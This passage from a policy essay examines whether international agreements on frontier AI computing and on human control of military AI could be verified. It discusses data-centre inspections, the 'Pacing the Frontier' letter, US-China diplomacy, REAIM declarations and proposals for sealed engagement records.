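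Even this modest arrangement would reveal a lot. A series of simple compliance statements would show how often a laboratory ran large experiments, and records of chip failures would show how reliable a country's computing was. A rival could combine these records with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data to work out when the next model was due, or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. The rival could also store all the data and reanalyse it years later with better AI, so a state cannot know how much it is revealing.

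The article therefore requires what it calls filterability. The evidence of compliance must be technically separable from the secrets around it, and the inspected state must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they should not see is not enough. The missile sensor of the 1980s came close to filterability because it was used to settle one question about one object. The article calls it conjecture whether anyone can do the same for frontier computing against a hostile state.

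Some leaks are easy to prevent. If a secretariat reported on the first of every month, including months without any large runs, the timing of its reports would reveal nothing. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could agree to delay some checks until the information is less sensitive, but a delay gives a cheat more time. In Gan's example of a two-country pause, a follower that starts cheating after two years needs 5.7 months to catch up, and a three-month delay would take up more than half of that time.

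However well equipment protects a state's secrets, it cannot give governments a common interest in warning each other. Both benefit from warning if they expect a lead in AI to be brief, but a leader that expects to win a permanent advantage has no reason to warn anyone.

### The more optimistic case

Harack and colleagues, a large group led from Oxford, reached a more hopeful conclusion in July 2025. They made four pessimistic assumptions about how hard verification would be:

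- Developers can train a large model across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can do.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even this secret work.

They then rated examples from five families of agreements, treating rules for data centres and for weapons separately.

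| Family | Example | Could states verify it in 2025? | After five years of serious work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources | Working towards a common international goal | Yes | Yes |
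| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to a dangerous computation | No | Perhaps |
| Regulate data centres | Rules for training and using models | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Rules for weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits in the first two rows arise because the sender has to accept the risk that the recipient will misuse what it receives.

Their first main finding is that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, though rules for data centres would need a few years of serious preparation. The second is that some activities, especially the use of AI in weapons, face technical and political barriers that may prevent agreement. The third is that governments and researchers can improve the prospects now, for example by tracking chips and testing how well hardware withstands attack.

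Harack and colleagues reply directly to Vaynman and Volpe that earlier work judging verification politically infeasible had not considered ways to check a computation without revealing its contents. They propose that machines examine the secret data inside a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected, and release only the result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes in a summary of the research that a person standing beside a computer learns essentially nothing about what it is computing. Human visitors would therefore be a small risk by comparison, but they could also verify very little.

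The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both doubt that states will let rivals examine AI weapons. They differ over data centres, where checks would depend on equipment that engineers have tried only in small pilots, and never against a state determined to defeat it. Vaynman and Volpe's forecast of "insurmountable challenges" is too strong for data centres, but nobody has yet shown that the Oxford design works. The Oxford group also says that none of this will happen without political will. It assumes governments will have that will, although its other assumptions are pessimistic.

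### What AI companies' employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down. It had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 by the time Willison wrote about it in August. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

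The best argument for the letter is that a company that slows down alone would lose ground to its rivals. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a growing consensus among the people who build AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say the companies want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the letter, wrote that the world should start building the capacity for verifiable international coordination even if it never needs to use it.

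The letter never mentions verification, and its signatories want different things. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that their published comments contradict each other. One OpenAI employee wrote that the world might urgently need a slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another opposed stopping. thezvi quotes one count that puts the signatories at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff but only 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, although they included some of the most senior people.

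This vagueness is defensible, because a government can fund research on verification before it decides what to verify. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the letter a week later in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). But the signatories' employers hold most of the secrets that inspections would put at risk. Their support will mean more if they let someone test verification equipment in a data centre they use.

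### Washington and Beijing

President Trump has said that he would not open American AI work to China. The best argument for this is that the country that is ahead has more to lose from inspections. A Chinese inspector who learned a new training method could save Chinese companies months of work, while an American inspector might learn less in return. If the American lead is also likely to last, the United States would give up a lot for a warning about China's work that it does not expect to need.

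However, a government that refuses inspectors cannot expect other states to admit its own. During the Cold War the United States usually wanted inspections more than the Soviet Union did, because Soviet officials could learn a lot about America from its newspapers, while American officials had no comparable source on the Soviet Union. China is likewise more closed than the United States today, so the United States would probably gain more than China from an exchange of basic facts, such as the number and location of large data centres. Trump's refusal protects American laboratories, but it also leaves the United States knowing less about Chinese ones.

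Export controls make mutual access harder still. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 the US government held back the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and made the company divide it into restricted tiers, shortly after restricting two of Anthropic's models. Officials who worry about foreigners merely using a model are unlikely to let a Chinese team inspect its training. There is a good reason for the controls, since they can slow a rival without relying on its promises.

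American export controls give China a reason to refuse a count of its chips. An honest list would include smuggled chips and show American officials which controls had failed. An agreement could rule out punishment for past smuggling, but the officials would still learn how to stop future shipments. China might accept a register that covered only new chips, but this would be less useful for finding a secret project.

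China's foreign ministry also rejected the idea of a slowdown when it criticized American AI executives in September. Beijing's best argument, which Salib describes, is that a deal to slow down could keep China in second place. Chinese officials also have reason to fear that inspectors would help Washington find the weak points in their chip industry.

The argument about second place does not apply to an exchange of warnings, which would let both countries continue development. An American promise to pace development would also be worth more to China if China could check it. The September summit produced no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, faster work on military crisis communications and further cooperation through a Board of Trade. Analysts valued the resulting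 working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. The groups could discuss what evidence each government would need from the other, even while both refuse to provide it.

### Is an agreement with China unverifiable?

American opponents of *Pacing the Frontier* say that nobody could verify compliance with such an agreement. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that AI gives off no gases for satellites to detect, and that inspectors could not supervise companies in a vast authoritarian country. It concludes that a deal would in practice slow only the United States.

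If an American company broke an AI agreement, journalists, courts or its own employees might well expose it, whereas a Chinese company's violation could stay secret for longer. American negotiators also worried that Soviet arms control violations would stay hidden. They concluded that they needed inspections, which they secured in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

The claim about satellites is partly wrong, because they can find very large data centres, though not small sites or the computations themselves. For an agreement signed today, the objection is still close to the Oxford group's assessment that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules for data centres. But calling such an agreement unverifiable by nature goes too far, and the objection is a poor one to the letter, which called for the missing verification tools.

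The Dossier also compares a pacing agreement to the Paris climate framework, under which the United States promised early cuts while China could let its emissions rise until about 2030. The complaint is about unequal terms, which anyone could read before signing and which inspectors would not have made fairer.

Dodge (2026) makes a more scholarly version of the objection in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*. According to its foreword, the book shows that for a century Americans have expected other parties to keep their agreements faithfully, with results that have repeatedly put the United States at a disadvantage. Japan's oversized cruisers support this view. But Coe and Vaynman count the naval treaties as a partial success because they held down spending on large warships for more than a decade. The record is a good reason to reject agreements that depend on trust, and it strengthens the case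 for inspections.

Governments' views of inspection can also change faster than the technology. The Soviet Union rejected American proposals for intrusive inspections in the early 1980s and accepted a narrower version a few years later, under new leaders. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by the New Books Network (2026), argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. Such an opening may not last long, so engineers would need to have tested the equipment beforehand.

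## Military AI and the promise of human control

On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi apparently agreed that humans must take part in important military decisions that involve AI. Governments have promised responsible use of military AI several times since 2023, but none of these promises lets outsiders check whether an armed force keeps it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two presidents met in Shenzhen, and the public learned of the understanding a day later, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it to CNBC. "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. In the same interview he also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation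 should be launched without a human being involved".

Under the first version, a drone could not decide by itself to fire at even one truck. Under the second, an officer could order 200 drones to destroy any military vehicle they found in a valley over the next 12 hours, and the drones would choose every target.

Neither version appeared in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military use. The White House did not answer Frudd's request for comment on the understanding (*Bessent*, 2026). Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts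 meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on 19 November, but its four points include nuclear risks and not AI (Ozimek, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, 2026).

The only public evidence that China accepted a rule on military AI is therefore the word of one American official. Bessent may well be right, since the Chinese account is compatible with his. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was much narrower, but both governments published it. If a Chinese drone chose its own target, Beijing could point out that it had never published a promise to prevent this.

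Bessent also said that the race for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding. This is doubtful, because armed forces want AI partly for its speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army hopes to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. A force that waits for a human to decide loses some of that speed. The United States is expanding its use of autonomous weapons too. In September its secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two Senate bills that aim to preserve human judgment in the American armed forces have not passed, Frudd reports.

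### The declarations since 2023

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states promised, among other things, to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, train the people who use them, test each system for defined uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that provision before other states endorsed the text. The declaration is not legally binding, and each state judges its own compliance.

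The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which have produced three texts.

| Text | States in favour | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 by the end of 2024 | Launched it | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
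| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163 | Voted against | Abstained |

Only 35 of the 85 states at the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Others have joined since, and Spain's foreign ministry now lists 45 states in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), 24 of them NATO members.

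The A Coruña text contains the most useful material for verification. In it, REAIM asks states to keep audit trails, report incidents, certify systems where appropriate, and set up clear procedures for reviewing operations afterwards. However, these records would stay inside each state. REAIM encourages states to share their policies and methods of legal review with one another only where this is "consistent with national security", and it puts a similar condition on visits to facilities, so a state could refuse every request and still claim to comply.

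*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, suggests several reasons why states drew back, including worse relations between the United States and both China and Europe, and a delay that lost the summits momentum. These explanations are more convincing than the idea that states drew back because the promises had become more concrete, since the text has so many exceptions that states would have to do little to follow it.

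RSIS also notes that the text left out three of the five main recommendations of REAIM's own expert commission. One of the omitted recommendations was a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers have consistently resisted outside rules. All of them voted against a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons or abstained, although Xi and Biden had already promised each other to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

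The UN has focused on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate rules for them. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. China says it will support binding rules when conditions are ripe, a position that the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls calculated ambiguity.

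Three weeks later, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva, where they decide by consensus. The News' *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The parties settled for asking a group of government experts to develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

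### Why human control is hard to see

If the United States and China put Bessent's first version in writing, no weapon would be allowed to fire until a human had decided that it should. An inspector who examined a weapon would still struggle to tell whether its owner obeyed that rule. Phalanx, a gun that American and allied warships use against incoming missiles, can find, track and shoot at a target by itself, or wait for the crew's permission. It looks the same in both modes, and the crew can change the setting at a console, so an inspection would prove little about which mode the crew used later. The owner of a drone could also install different software after the inspector left.

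States have good reasons for wanting automatic modes. A sailor cannot carefully consider each shot when several missiles will arrive within seconds. An enemy can jam the radio link to a remote-controlled drone, so a drone that can finish an attack alone is more useful. Activists quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* say armed forces have already used drones that can strike independently in some conflicts. A rule is therefore more likely to restrict how forces use such weapons than to ban the ability to strike independently, and evidence of compliance has to come from how the weapons are used.

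Outsiders can occasionally see signs of autonomy. If a drone hits a moving vehicle after jammers have cut its radio link, it was probably steering itself. But a human may have chosen that vehicle before the link failed, which would satisfy the rule.

Even proof that a person approved an attack may not show that the person exercised judgement. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer misidentified the jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and a British inquiry found that their training had emphasised quick reactions and trust in the system. Humans were involved, as Bessent's rule requires, but they did not correct the computer's error. Liao expects commanders under wartime pressure to come to rely on AI recommendations in the same way unless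 someone defines which decisions humans must make.

Approval rates are hard to interpret. An operator who receives 120 recommendations an hour has 30 seconds for each. If the operator approves 98 per cent of them, the machine may usually be right, or the operator may barely be looking. Trainers could find out which by mixing ten false targets, such as ambulances, into an exercise. An operator who normally catches half of such errors would approve all ten only about once in a thousand exercises, so one who does approve all ten is very probably catching far fewer than half.

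The REAIM text lists training and fatigue among the factors that should determine how much human involvement is appropriate. It does not set a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of decisions per operator, either of which a verifier could check.

### Evidence that armed forces could share

Because the weapon itself provides little evidence, verification would have to rely mainly on information about the people who use it and the procedures they follow.

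| Evidence | What it would prove | What it would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures for legal review | Who examines new weapons, and what they ask | Very little; a finished review would describe the weapon |
| Test methods | The state knows how to look for failures | What the testers worry about; results would reveal weaknesses |
| Training rules | What operators are supposed to do | Tactics and the expected pace of operations |
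| Observed exercises | A particular crew can reject bad recommendations | Reaction times and the performance of sensors |
| Sealed records of engagements | What an operator saw and ordered in one attack | Little until someone opens them; then images and targeting methods |

Legal reviews are the easiest place to start. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. The article does not require states to publish their reviews, so governments could begin by describing their procedures. The most useful detail would be whether a software update triggers a new review, because approval of the original version means little if an update changes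 how the weapon selects targets. A description of procedures would not show that the lawyers can stop a weapon, and an old review that rejected one would be better evidence.

Rivals could also exchange methods such as the false-target test without exchanging scores. They would have more reason to hide the conditions in which a system had passed. Under the REAIM text, states should link each system to the uses they have tested it for, but an enemy who learned that a drone had passed only in deserts would know to fight it in a forest.

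Outsiders can sometimes check whether a force follows a training rule if the rule contains numbers. Without such a check, the rule looks like weak evidence because a force can ignore its own manual. Suppose the manual gives an operator at least five minutes for each target and a unit has declared ten operators. The unit can then approve at most 120 targets an hour. An opponent who counts 400 separate attacks in an hour knows that the unit has broken the rule or has more operators than it declared. Prisoners and deserters could also report that the force does not follow its manual.

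States have long observed one another's military exercises. The Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures for Europe, requires states to invite foreign observers to exercises with 13,000 or more troops. In an exercise with AI weapons, observers could choose the false targets and see whether the crew rejected them. But the host could use its best crew and set the weapon to wait for approval only that day, so the exercise would show that the force can keep human control without showing that it will do so in a war. REAIM suggests joint table-top exercises, which cost less and disclose less about each state's forces but produce no evidence about real crews.

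### Sealed records of engagements

Only records of actual attacks could show how a force behaves in combat. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed keeping such records in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). The weapon and its control station would record what the operator saw and ordered. The state would keep the record secret but give an international body a cryptographic hash of it. Verifiers could use the same kind of commitment for data centre traffic. After a suspicious incident, the state would open the record to investigators, who would check it against the hash.

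If the hash matched, investigators could see whether the operator had a clear picture of the target, how long the decision took, and whether the operator had rejected other recommendations that day. A record showing that an operator approved 40 attacks in 40 seconds would be strong evidence that the machine had made the decisions.

The state could cheat by staging a human decision before sealing the record, or by not sealing one at all. A short deadline, for example requiring the hash within five minutes of an attack, would make staging harder because the state would have little time to fake a convincing record. If investigators find drone wreckage at the site of an attack and the state has no sealed record for that time and place, it has broken the rule whether or not a human was in control.

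A short deadline creates another problem, because a rival could tell from the timing of the hashes when and how often the force was fighting. The state could hide this by sending a fixed number of hashes every five minutes, most of them for empty records. But it could then submit hashes of two different records of the same attack and later reveal whichever record looked better. To prevent this, the weapon would need tamper-resistant hardware that signed only one record for each attack, and the other side would have to trust that hardware.

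No state is likely to open its targeting records to an enemy during a war. But after a single incident in peacetime, such as a drone firing on another country's patrol boat, the state that owned the drone would have a reason to open the record if it showed that the attack was a mistake. Trump and Xi's governments have agreed to improve crisis communications between their militaries, and a sealed record would make an explanation over that channel easier to believe.

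### Allies and rivals

NATO members can share far more than this. In 2021 they adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including that humans must be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. In 2023 NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard to help governments and companies check new AI projects against these principles and international law. Allies operate many of the same weapons and fight alongside one another, so an undetected fault in one country's system can kill another country's troops, as happened to the Tornado's crew. They therefore have good reason to exchange test results and failure reports that they would not give an opponent.

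States outside the alliance, such as China, would have little reason to trust a certificate that an American system meets a NATO standard, because the certifiers would be on the American side. Certification also takes place before a weapon enters service. It would show allies that the designers had provided for human control, but they would still need evidence from exercises and engagement records to learn whether crews kept control in practice.

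The conflict between transparency and security is most severe between rivals, because the details that would prove human control of a weapon are often those that would help defeat it. Rivals could begin by discussing invented cases, which would reveal no real weapon. Liao told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war. American and Chinese officers could work through such scenarios and state for each one whether a human had been sufficiently involved. One case could be the officer who sends 200 drones into a valley. If the two sides gave different answers, they would know that Trump and Xi had not agreed on the same rule.

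The two governments could then publish the understanding in identical words, with a definition of "major". Meanwhile, the experts in Geneva could add to their draft a duty to keep engagement records. Any such duty would need the consent of the United States, Russia and China, and the United States and Russia have just opposed any binding rules.
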